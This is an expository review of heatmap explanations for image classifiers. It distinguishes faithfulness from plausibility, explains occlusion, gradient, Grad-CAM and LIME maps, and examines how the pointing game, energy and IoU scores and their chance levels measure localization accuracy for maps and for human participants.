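# Do local explanations of image classifiers help people find the relevant regions? Faithfulness, plausibility and localization accuracy

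## What does a local explanation claim, and when is it faithful or plausible?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or kinds of brain tumour. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn in millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have therefore built tools that explain a label with a second picture, in which colour marks the parts of the image that supposedly led to it. A doctor might use such a picture to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use one to trace an error to something the model should have ignored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives both as cases where the explanation has to be true to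 the model. An explanation that looks sensible to the doctor or the developer may still fail that requirement.

### The output and its explanation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard arrangement: a colour image passes through a series of layers and comes out as a list of probabilities, one for each class. The last step, called softmax, turns a raw score $S_c$ for each class $c$ into a probability:

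$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Anyone explaining a prediction has to choose which of these numbers to explain. The choice matters because the probability of "boat" can go up when only the scores of other classes go down. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for that reason.

Their paper contains an example of each of the two broad kinds of explanation, global and local. For the global explanation, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to maximize the score of a chosen class, with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The resulting image shows what the network associates with that class in general, not in any particular photograph. For the local explanation, they ranked the pixels of a single photograph by their influence on a class score. A local explanation accounts for one output for one image, here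 by marking the regions that supposedly influenced it.

The marking is usually a heatmap, also called a saliency map. A heatmap is an image-sized grid of scores, shown as colours, for how much each pixel or region matters to the output. An attribution method is an algorithm that computes a heatmap from a model and an image.

Local explanations can't simply be generalized to the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a feature can matter to the model overall but not for a particular input, or the reverse. A user therefore learns little about how the classifier treats boats from a heatmap of one boat. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing people who want to judge the whole model explanations for a small, varied set of examples.

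### Four ways to compute a heatmap

The most direct method is occlusion. Write $I$ for the image and $I_{\setminus p}$ for the same image with a grey square over the patch $p$. The heat at $p$ is

$$H(p) = S_c(I) - S_c(I_{\setminus p})$$

A patch's importance is the drop in the class score when the patch is covered. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across test photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" when a ball was still visible. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps. The size of the square and the length of the step determine how coarse the map is. A 32-pixel square that moves 16 pixels at a time over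 a 224-pixel image produces a 13 × 13 grid and requires 169 extra runs of the network.

The input gradient replaces covering with nudging. Simonyan and colleagues start from the case of a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. There the size of the weight is the importance of the pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels:

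$$H(i,j) = \max_{k}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}}\right|$$

Here $k$ runs over the colour channels. This definition counts a pixel as important if a tiny change in its colour would change the class score a lot. The map has one value per pixel, the finest grid of the four methods, and takes a single backward pass through the network. The absolute value discards the sign, so pixels that count for the class look the same as pixels that count against it. The map also measures the effect of tiny changes rather than removal, so it can miss a large patch of sky that may be essential to the output even though no small shift in its shade would alter the score.

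Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, objected that pixel-level maps of this family look nearly identical whichever class one asks about, so that in a photograph of a cat and a dog the "cat" map also marks the dog. Their alternative works on the inside of the network. Each layer of a convolutional network holds a stack of small grids called feature maps, and each grid $A^k$ records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer and computes

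$$H = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The method adds up the feature maps, weights each one by how strongly the class score responds to it on average, and keeps only what counts in favour of the class.

Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map is a 14 × 14 grid, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph by interpolation, producing the smooth contours that a user sees in the overlay. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that each cell of a 14 × 14 map covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is fine enough to find the informative part of a hand but too coarse to separate the fingers. Other networks end in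 even coarser grids. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) used final grids of 7 × 7 for everyday photographs and 8 × 8 for brain scans. On the scans, the average pituitary tumour covered 1.41% of the image, or 0.90 of a cell, and no choice of weights can show where a tumour lies within a single cell.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the network. It first cuts the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and then makes many altered copies in which a random selection of these segments is grey. For each copy $z$ it notes which segments are still on, as a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, and asks the classifier for the class probability $f(z)$. Then it looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

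$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2$$

with no more than $K$ weights different from zero. The factor $\pi(z)$ makes copies close to the original count for more. The weight of a segment is thus an estimate of how much its presence adds to the class probability. In their example with photographs Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10.

LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so its map is only as fine as its segments. Because segments tend to follow visible edges, the segmentation alone can make the highlighted area match an object's outline. LIME also can't explain some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no set of segments can express because the tone covers the whole image.

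These formulas measure four different quantities, all called importance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, because each has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the image with, or which altered images count as near. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same output was below 0.5. Two heatmaps can therefore disagree even when both are computed correctly. It is also somewhat unclear which question the user wanted answered. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and finds no consensus on which kind of question saliency maps are meant to answer.

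### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for distinguishing two older terms, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about natural language processing, but the definitions apply unchanged to images.

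Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input were more relevant to the decision than others. This claim can be false and still be persuasive. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge has no reason to doubt it, which may make this the worst possible outcome in this case.

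They therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot test its faithfulness. If people already understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with human labels cannot test faithfulness either, because those labels express what the model should have relied on. Explanations of wrong outputs must be as testable as explanations of correct ones.

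They also ask researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which images.

### A boat classifier that relies on water

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a classifier on photographs in which nearly every boat is on water and almost nothing else is, and the classifier comes to rely on water. For a photograph of a white sailing boat in a harbour, it outputs "boat" with probability 0.95. Painting over only the boat in grey lowers the probability to 0.93, while painting over only the water lowers it to 0.10. Water is a spurious cue here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what the label means.

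Suppose a classifier recognises a boat mainly from the harbour water around it. If an attribution method produces a heatmap that highlights the hull and the sail, most people would accept it. That heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier hardly needed those regions. A heatmap from another method that highlights the water instead of the boat is faithful but implausible. A user who expects to see the boat highlighted may well conclude that the second method is broken, even though its heatmap correctly reveals a reliance on water that will make the classifier fail on a boat on a trailer.

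The same map of the hull and the sail would be perfectly faithful if it came from a different classifier that did recognise boats by their shape. Looking at a map therefore can't establish whether it is faithful, because that depends on how the classifier works, and the map doesn't contain that information.

Real classifiers have had this fault. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) compares two models on the class "boat". An older model built on Fisher vectors relied mostly on water at the bottom of the image, while a deep neural network relied on the silhouette of the boat. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the winning method in PASCAL VOC, a standard object recognition contest, also recognised boats by water, trains by rails and horses by a copyright watermark. Part of the evidence for these findings comes from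 heatmaps, which makes it weaker than it sounds. The comparison of the two boat models also tests behaviour, but on only one image, a shipwreck on dry land, which the Fisher vector model classified as "aeroplane".

### Object, evidence and reported regions

The boat example involves two regions of the image that are easily confused. The object region is the pixels that people have annotated as the object or lesion named by the label, here the hull and the sail. The evidence region is the pixels that the model's output depends on, whether or not they belong to the object. In this example, it is the water. Studies with human participants add a reported region, which is the pixels a participant marks or selects when a researcher asks where the evidence or the target is.

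Localization accuracy is how well a region marked by a heatmap or a person agrees with a reference region. A statement about localization accuracy is incomplete without its reference region, because the heatmap that marks the water scores near zero against the object region and near perfect against the evidence region.

Annotators can draw an object region by hand, but not an evidence region, because, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note, the evidence a model relies on is internal and may not match any annotation. Researchers have to infer the evidence region from how the output changes when they alter the image, or create one with a planted cue, a feature they add at a known place so that a model will learn to use it. For example, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, put a coloured square in the upper-left corner of training images and correlated its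 colour with the label.

Medical images show why the difference between faithfulness and plausibility matters. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared heatmaps for two kinds of brain tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, which occupied a similar number of grid cells. The heat inside the tumour outline was typically 4.2 times what a uniform map would put there for meningiomas, but only 1.7 times for gliomas. Meningiomas have sharp margins, whereas gliomas blur into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling, so the classifier may have used changes outside the outline. A faithful map would then score poorly even though it correctly showed what the classifier used. This explanation is a conjecture, and an unfaithful map would score just as poorly. One way to make progress is to test whether the classifier relies on the lesion before evaluating any map. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026)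 does this for mammograms by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and checking whether the classifier's score drops more than when patches of the same shape elsewhere in the breast are filled in the same way.

The evidence region is not always unique. Suppose the harbour photograph has water on both sides of a pier, and either stretch is enough for the output "boat". A heatmap that marks only the left stretch passes a test of sufficiency, because that stretch alone keeps the probability high, but fails a test of comprehensiveness, because removing it changes nothing. Both tests are standard measures of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria, along with a third that compares predicted with actual changes in the score, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They take this to mean that "accurately represents the model's behaviour"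 leaves choices open, and that these must depend on the purpose of the explanation. That seems right for the pier, since a developer who wants to know everything that could trigger a false "boat" needs both stretches marked, while someone who wants one adequate reason needs only the left.

### How recent papers use the words

Recent work still uses Jacovi and Goldberg's two definitions, for instance *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). In work on images, though, plausibility often has a narrower meaning. Dembinsky and colleagues define it as agreement between an explanation and human annotations, and compute it from the outline of the object. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical AI, defines it as alignment with domain knowledge or ground truth. In its example, which resembles the boat example, a map highlights patient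 information in the background of a scan. The map scores low on plausibility against the tumour outline, but may still describe a flawed classifier correctly.

In this narrower sense, plausibility is localization accuracy measured against the object region, and no person needs to see the map. The two senses usually agree, but not always. People might find a small hot spot on the sail convincing even though it covers only a fraction of the boat's outline. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) departs further from the original meaning. It counts an explanation as plausible if its concepts are relevant to the model behaviour under study, and it uses a language model to determine which concepts are relevant. Below, plausibility has its wider meaning of how well an explanation matches what people expect or find convincing, and overlap with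 an annotated outline is one way to estimate it.

Faithfulness has a more stable meaning but several synonyms. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" interchangeably with it, and Shanklin and colleagues find "completeness" used the same way. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, groups correctness and completeness under "fidelity" on the grounds that they can't be cleanly separated in practice. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, has the most concrete definition for heatmaps. By that definition, a faithful map matches the evidence region, identifying all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

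The distinction matters in practice because a developer who looks only at heatmaps can overestimate how much training has improved a classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues trained classifiers on images with shortcuts such as the coloured square. Some of their training objectives push the model's heatmap towards the outline of the object. These objectives raised a plausibility score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but average accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points, and higher plausibility did not reliably bring higher fidelity.

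### Two tasks for the user

A person may use a heatmap to find out which parts of the image the model used. For example, a developer may be auditing the boat classifier, or a doctor may wonder whether a diagnosis rests on the lesion or on a label in the corner of the scan. The right answer is then the evidence region, even if it looks odd. A person may also use a heatmap to find a target, such as a boat in a crowded harbour or a tumour in a scan. In that case the right answer is the object region, and the model's reasons matter only as far as they help the person find it.

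If a classifier relies only on the object, the two answers are the same and one faithful map serves both purposes. For the boat classifier, the answers differ. The faithful map of the water helps the developer but highlights the wrong part of the picture for someone looking for the boat. The unfaithful map of the hull and the sail helps that person find the boat but misleads the developer about what the classifier relies on.

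Researchers have mixed these tasks from the start. Zeiler and Fergus introduced their grey square to ask whether a model identifies the object's location or just uses the surrounding context, which is a question about evidence. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most influential pixels to correspond to the object's location, and used their maps to draw boxes around objects in a localization contest. Selvaraju and colleagues included this expectation in their standard for a good visual explanation, which should "localize the target category in the image", so by their standard a truthful map of the boat classifier is a bad explanation.

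Success at a task does not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people reach their goal, as a quality separate from faithfulness and plausibility. With images, if a participant finds the boat faster because the map highlights the hull, the map is useful for finding boats. Testing whether it also conveyed what the classifier relied on requires comparing the region the participant would report as the evidence with the water, which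 the classifier actually used.

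## How is localization accuracy measured, for a heatmap and for a person?

Localization accuracy measures how well a marked region matches a reference region. A heatmap assigns a value to every pixel instead of marking a region, so whoever scores it has to decide whether to count only the highest-valued pixel, the values of all pixels, or every pixel above a threshold. Each choice has its own score, and the same heatmap can score well on one and poorly on another. People answer with a box, a click or a choice between pictures, and each type of answer needs its own scoring rule.

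### The pointing game, energy and overlap

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which looks only at the hottest pixel of the map. If that pixel lies inside the annotated object, the image counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. Over a set of images,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits}+\text{misses}}$$

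The reference region was a bounding box for photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and a pixel-level mask for those from COCO. The chance level of the game is the probability that the hottest pixel would hit a reference region $R$ if it fell at a random place. This probability is $|R|/N$, where $|R|$ is the number of pixels in the region and $N$ the number in the image.

The pointing game tests whether a map finds objects. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they wanted maps to localize well, in addition to visualizing and explaining a classifier's decision. In one of their examples, the map for "father" in a family photograph mostly highlighted the child, and they suggested that the classifier's concept of a father may depend on a child being present. If so, the map is informative about the classifier, but it would count as a miss in the pointing game if the man were the reference.

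Testing a single pixel also ignores the rest of the map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version, because earlier work had found the original too forgiving. Every pixel with heat above a threshold counts as a hit if it is inside the box and a miss if it is outside. The threshold is set so that the pixels above it hold a chosen share of the map's total heat, or energy. When that share is 100%, the threshold is zero, so every pixel with positive heat counts and the accuracy becomes very low.

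Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, removed the threshold. Their energy-based pointing game measures the share of the heat that falls inside the reference:

$$E(H,R) = \frac{\sum_{i\in R} H_i}{\sum_{i} H_i}$$

A map with equal heat everywhere scores $|R|/N$, so the chance level is the same as before. Wang and colleagues used bounding boxes, although they conceded that masks would be more accurate. They left out images whose object filled more than half the picture, where even a uniform map would have scored above 0.5. *SS-CAM* (2020) applied the same formula to 2,000 photographs and three networks. Its new method did best on two of the three, by small margins.

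The energy formula assumes that heatmap values are never negative, but many methods give negative values to regions that count against the class. Benchmarks often take absolute values first, which treats evidence against the class the same as evidence for it.

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions with sharp borders. For a marked region $A$ and a reference $R$,

$$\text{IoU}(A,R) = \frac{|A\cap R|}{|A\cup R|}$$

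The score is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It falls when $A$ misses part of the reference or includes area outside it. A participant's box already has sharp borders, but a heatmap needs a cut-off to turn it into a region, and the cut-off affects the score. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, avoided IoU for this reason. *Evaluating Explainability* avoids the cut-off in its mammogram example by centring a square on the hottest area and comparing it with a square around the lesion, but the result then depends on the size of the square.

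IoU has no single chance level, because a guess can be large or small. If someone marks $n$ cells at random in an image of $N$ cells and the reference has $m$ cells, the expected overlap is $nm/N$ and the expected score is roughly

$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{nm/N}{n+m-nm/N}$$

### A worked example on 100 cells

In an image of 100 cells, the object region covers 20 cells. Experimenters have planted a 4-cell cue elsewhere, and the classifier relies on that cue alone, so those 4 cells are the evidence region. A heatmap peaks on the object, with 70% of its energy there, 10% on the cue and 20% on the rest of the background. A participant looks at the map and draws a 25-cell box that covers 18 cells of the object and none of the cue.

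The box and the object together cover 25 + 20 − 18 = 27 cells, so the participant's IoU is 18/27 = 0.67 against the object and 0 against the cue. The box is a good answer if the task was to find the object, but entirely wrong if the task was to identify what the classifier used. Scoring it only against the object would miss that error.

The map's IoU also depends on how the heat is spread within each region. Suppose one object cell holds 8% of the energy, eight hold 5% each and eleven hold 2% each. Each cue cell holds 2.5%. Six background cells hold 2% each, and the other 70 share the remaining 8%. A cut-off at half the peak value keeps nine cells, all on the object. A cut-off at a quarter of the peak keeps 30: the whole object, the whole cue and the six background cells that hold 2% each.

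| Answer and score | Against the object (chance) | Against the cue (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Map, pointing game | 1 (0.20) | 0 (0.04) |
| Map, energy | 0.70 (0.20) | 0.10 (0.04) |
| Map, IoU, cut-off at half the peak | 9/20 = 0.45 (0.07) | 0 (0.03) |
| Map, IoU, cut-off at a quarter of the peak | 20/30 = 0.67 (0.14) | 4/30 = 0.13 (0.04) |
| Participant's box, IoU | 18/27 = 0.67 (0.13) | 0 (0.04) |

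All the scores against the object look respectable, even though a faithful map would have put all its heat on the cue. Lowering the cut-off alone raises the map's IoU from 0.45 to 0.67, which happens to match the participant's score. Their errors differ, however. The map's region covers the whole object and ten cells outside it, while the participant's box misses two of the object's cells and includes seven outside it.

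IoU is also hard to interpret when the reference is small. The 30-cell region contains the entire cue but scores only 0.13, the highest IoU a region of that size can have with a 4-cell reference. Someone who drew a 25-cell box around the cue would score at most 0.16. A low IoU against a small cue can therefore mean that the person missed the cue or that they found it but marked too large an area. Reporting the share of the cue that the marked region covers distinguishes the two cases. In this example, the share is 4/4 for the map at the lower cut-off and 0/4 for the participant.

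A uniform map would put 0.04 of its heat on the cue, so even the low energy score of 0.10 means that the heat there is 2.5 times as dense as chance. For the object, it is 3.5 times as dense. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the same kind of ratio for brain tumours. It makes references of different sizes easier to compare, although its maximum still depends on size and is 25 for the cue but only 5 for the object.

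The IoU expected by chance also depends on the participant's strategy. Selecting 25 cells at random gives an expected IoU of about 0.13 with the object, while marking the whole image gives 20/100 = 0.20. Because participants can raise their score this way without knowing where the object is, studies have reason to limit the size of the box or to report it.

### Chance levels in practice

These corrections matter because real objects are often large and central. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues scored 13 attribution methods on eight classifiers. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer. The others were vision transformers of various designs, which cut the image into patches. In the original design, each patch can draw on information from every other patch. The 1,000 test images came from ImageNet-S,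 a set of photographs with a pixel mask for each object. For the pointing game, Nishankar and colleagues replaced each mask with the smallest box around it.

These boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and random points landed inside them 61% of the time. A pointing-game score of 0.61 on these images is therefore what a method would get without looking at the image or the classifier. Rescaling a score $s$ with chance level $c$ to

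$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

puts chance at 0 and perfection at 1. On ViT-B/16, a transformer of the original design, the plain input gradient scored 0.65, which sounds moderately good. On the rescaled measure it is 0.10.

High scores are also hard to interpret. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92, and Grad-CAM reached 1.00 on three of the transformers. Nishankar and colleagues attribute these scores to the large, central boxes, because any compact map concentrated near the middle will peak inside nearly all of them. A random point is therefore a lenient baseline for photographs. A map that always peaks at the centre would be a stricter baseline, because people tend to centre their subjects and it would score well without containing any information about the classifier.

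Some methods scored below the chance level of 0.61, which means that their peaks tended to avoid the object. Grad-CAM scored 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose attention needs less computation than usual, and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored 0.49 on ViT-B/16. The researchers suspect that EfficientViT's final feature grid is too flat for Grad-CAM to find the right place. In 20 images, the heat in that grid varied about half as much as in a comparable transformer. This explanation seems plausible, but the pointing game can't confirm it, because a classifier that relied on the background would also produce low scores.

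Nishankar and colleagues also computed the share of energy inside the exact mask. The masks covered 18% of the image on average, so the chance score was 0.18. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the input gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM had seemed superior largely because the methods were scored against boxes.

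That conclusion is probably too strong, since their comparison changes two things at once: it replaces the box with the mask and the peak with all of the heat. A method could put the peak on the object in every image and still spread half the heat elsewhere. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) helps separate the two changes because it reports ordinary pointing-game scores, which use only the peak, against ImageNet-S masks. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored 0.873 on that test. Nishankar and colleagues report 0.98 for the peak against boxes and 0.58 for the share of heat inside masks. The two studies used different images and different trained versions of the network, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. They suggest that most of Grad-CAM's drop comes from counting all the heat, and a smaller part from replacing the box with the mask.

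Using a box instead of a mask matters more for a weak method. The input gradient on ViT-B/16 scored 0.65 against boxes in one study and 0.361 against masks in the other. This makes sense because a peak that lands almost anywhere has a good chance of falling in a box that fills most of the image. In the 100-cell example, suppose the object has an irregular outline and its bounding box has 30 cells. Measured against the box, the map's energy score would stay at 0.70 or rise, while chance would rise from 0.20 to 0.30. If the cue sat in a corner of the box, heat on the cue would count as heat on the object.

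Rankings of methods also varied across networks. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing-game scores on each network and compared the rankings in pairs. The average rank correlation was 0.35 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation), and it was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method that localizes well on a convolutional network may be a poor choice for a transformer. With only eight networks, they could statistically confirm large differences between methods but not the exact order.

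Scores are also hard to compare between sets of images. In *Playing the Network Backward*, one method with fixed settings put 71.1% of its heat inside the masks on ImageNet-S but only 45.9% on PASCAL VOC. Without the chance level for each set, we can't tell how much of this drop comes from worse maps and how much from smaller objects.

Measured chance levels for overlap scores are rare. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) provides some for video, where the task is to locate a step of a procedure in time, such as opening a bottle. It includes two controls that use neither the model nor the content of the clip, one random and one that always favours the centre. The random control's peak fell inside the annotated step in 44% to 52% of clips, but the IoU between its top quarter of frames and the step was only 0.17 to 0.18.

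Several results look less impressive against those values. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, had an IoU of 0.16 to 0.17, no better than random, and the best method reached 0.24. The centre control scored only 0.11, so the middle of a clip was a poor guess in these videos, although the middle of a photograph is usually a good one. The scores are low partly because of the rule for selecting frames. If a step fills half the clip, even a perfect choice of a quarter of the frames can't score above 0.5.

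### Ties in coarse maps

The pointing game assumes that a map has one hottest pixel. The peak of a LIME map is a whole segment of tied pixels. The software library Quantus, which many benchmarks use, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the reference. If $M$ is the set of tied pixels, the rule is

$$\text{hit} \iff M\cap R \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose the hottest segment has eight cells and only one of them is on the object. Quantus counts this as a hit, but a user who looked at a random point in the segment would see background seven times out of eight.

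*Playing the Network Backward* measured the size of this effect on 565 images. KernelSHAP, which like LIME removes segments and estimates how much each one contributes, had the highest pointing-game score on ViT-B/16, at 0.961. Its hottest segment typically contained about 1,030 of the image's roughly 50,000 pixels, all tied for the highest value. When one of the tied pixels was drawn at random, KernelSHAP's expected score fell to 0.833, and LIME's fell from 0.897 to 0.693. LRP-γ, which passes the class score backwards through the network and usually has a single hottest pixel, stayed at 0.873, overtaking both.

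The paper also compares the methods at the same granularity by averaging each map over cells of 16 × 16 pixels and playing the game with the cell that has the highest average. On ViT-B/16, LRP-γ now leads with 0.968, compared with 0.903 for KernelSHAP. Averaging helps fine-grained maps because a single stray pixel can no longer decide the result. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, it raises the LRP-γ score from 0.692 to 0.908, although the method and the classifier are unchanged.

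Matching the cells gives every method a similar advantage from ties but doesn't remove that advantage. One method for transformers already produced maps with cells of 16 × 16 pixels, and its score stayed at 0.878, whereas a random pixel from its hottest cell would have scored 0.784. The matched scores are fairer for ranking methods, but the single-pixel scores are closer to what the game is meant to measure. Neither score measures how much heat lies elsewhere in the map. KernelSHAP put only 56.5% of its heat inside the masks, compared with 64.4% for LRP-γ.

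### How people give their answers

When a study asks people to report a region, the answer format determines how precise their answers can be and how often a guess is right, just as resolution does for a heatmap. The wording of the question determines the reference region for scoring those answers. With the same drawing tool, a study can ask people to mark the boat or to mark the part of the photograph that led the classifier to predict "boat".

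Drawing is the most detailed way to measure a person's localization. A participant draws a box, outlines an area freehand or paints over it, and the researcher computes the IoU with the reference. The drawing shows where participants think the region is and how far they think it extends. But part of the score reflects the tool and the participant's habits. A rectangular box can't follow the outline of a bicycle, and cautious participants may draw large boxes. In the 100-cell example, a large box would lower the IoU only slightly if the reference is the object, but greatly if it is the cue.

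Clicking is faster and avoids the question of size. The researcher can score a click the same way as the peak of a heatmap, with the area of the reference as the chance level, which is 0.20 for the object in the example and 0.04 for the cue. A click can show that someone noticed the right place, but not whether they think the classifier used a headlight or the whole car. Someone who believes that two separate regions matter can also mark only one of them, unless the study allows several clicks.

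In other designs, the researcher divides the image into segments and participants choose one or more of them. This removes the effect of drawing skill and makes it easy to compare a person's choice with a map from LIME. If the 100 cells form 25 equal segments and the cue fills one of them, a random guess is right 4% of the time. With only five options, it would be right 20% of the time. Segmentation also makes a small coloured square easier to suspect, because it gives the square its own border. Participants can't report evidence that cuts across the segments, or a property such as the overall tint of the image.

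Another format asks people to compare two copies of the photograph, one with the object covered and one with the cue covered, and predict which change would lower the classifier's score more. The researcher then runs the classifier on both copies to find the right answer, so nobody has to annotate a reference region. Of all the formats, this one comes closest to the definition of the evidence region. In the example, someone who trusts the map would choose the copy with the object covered and be wrong. However, a correct answer only shows that the participant could compare two regions the researcher had selected. They might never have thought of the cue without seeing it covered. The grey patch may also change the output for reasons unrelated to the missing content.

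Guessing is right half the time in this format, so a convincing result needs many correct answers. Someone who guesses on ten pairs has about a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right. Someone who guesses among 25 segments on ten images has about a 5.8% chance of getting at least two right. An accuracy of 80% in one study can therefore be about as strong evidence against guessing as 20% in another.

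Mohseni and colleagues mention two game-like formats. In one, participants see a blurred image and sharpen parts of it until they can answer a question about the picture. This records what a person needs to see to answer, which may have little to do with what a classifier used. In the other, participants mark regions of interest and then guess which regions earlier players marked. This encourages answers that others would share, so it measures common expectations more than individual ones.

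### Masks made by people, and how people rate maps

An object mask treats all parts of the object as equally important, but people find some parts more telling than others. Mohseni and colleagues built masks that record these differences. For each image, ten crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk circled the "salient area(s)" that explain the target object. Combining their answers gives a greyscale mask that is brighter where more people marked the image. In pictures of animals, annotators tended to select the face. The collection includes 1,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC and 100 from ImageNet.

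To correct for unsteady hands, the researchers cut every mask to the exact outline of the object. This also removed anything the annotators had deliberately circled outside the outline. If some of them thought that water helps to identify a boat, the final mask would not include the water. The masks are therefore graded versions of the object region and can't serve as a reference for context. Mohseni and colleagues say that the masks are not meant to measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

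To compare maps with masks, they scaled both to a common range and computed the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between a map's heat and the mask's value at each pixel. The score is one minus this error. This method needs no cut-off, but it can give a high score to a map that locates nothing. In an image of 100 cells, a blank map differs from a binary mask of 20 cells only in those 20 cells, so it scores 0.80 if the average covers the whole image. According to the paper, a map and a mask with no overlap would have an error of 1.0, but a plain average would be lower whenever both leave some of the same background dark. The absolute scores are therefore difficult to compare with those from other studies.

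The main experiment used 100 photographs of cats and dogs, with Grad-CAM maps from a single network. Scores against the human masks had a correlation of 0.896 with scores against ordinary object masks, which is not very surprising, since both masks stay within the same outline. Then 200 other crowdworkers rated how well the AI explained the object, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rated ten of the images after four practice images, which makes about 20 ratings per image if they were evenly spread.

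The ratings agreed much less with either score. The correlation was 0.428 for the human masks and 0.268 for the object masks, which when squared means the scores account for about 18% and 7% of the variation in the ratings. So masks that reflect human priorities seem to predict people's judgements better than outlines do, but not well. The difference between the two correlations is somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives a p-value of 0.002 for the larger one and below 0.001 for the smaller one, which can't both be right if the same test used the same number of observations.

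Some of the disagreement comes from the raters. No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps scored under 0.3 against both masks. Most of these maps highlighted only one animal in an image that contained more than one. The mask-based scores also didn't explain why people rated LIME's blocky maps differently from Grad-CAM's smooth ones, so the look of a map seems to influence its rating.

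Mohseni and colleagues also compared ratings of maps that put a lot of heat on the background with ratings of maps that missed much of the object. The slope relating error to ratings was −0.121 for background errors and −0.306 for missed parts. They conclude that people pay less attention to heat in the wrong place than to missing heat in the right place. The slopes are only indirect evidence for this, because they also depend on how much each kind of error varies between images. The lenient ratings for maps that missed a second animal are evidence against it.

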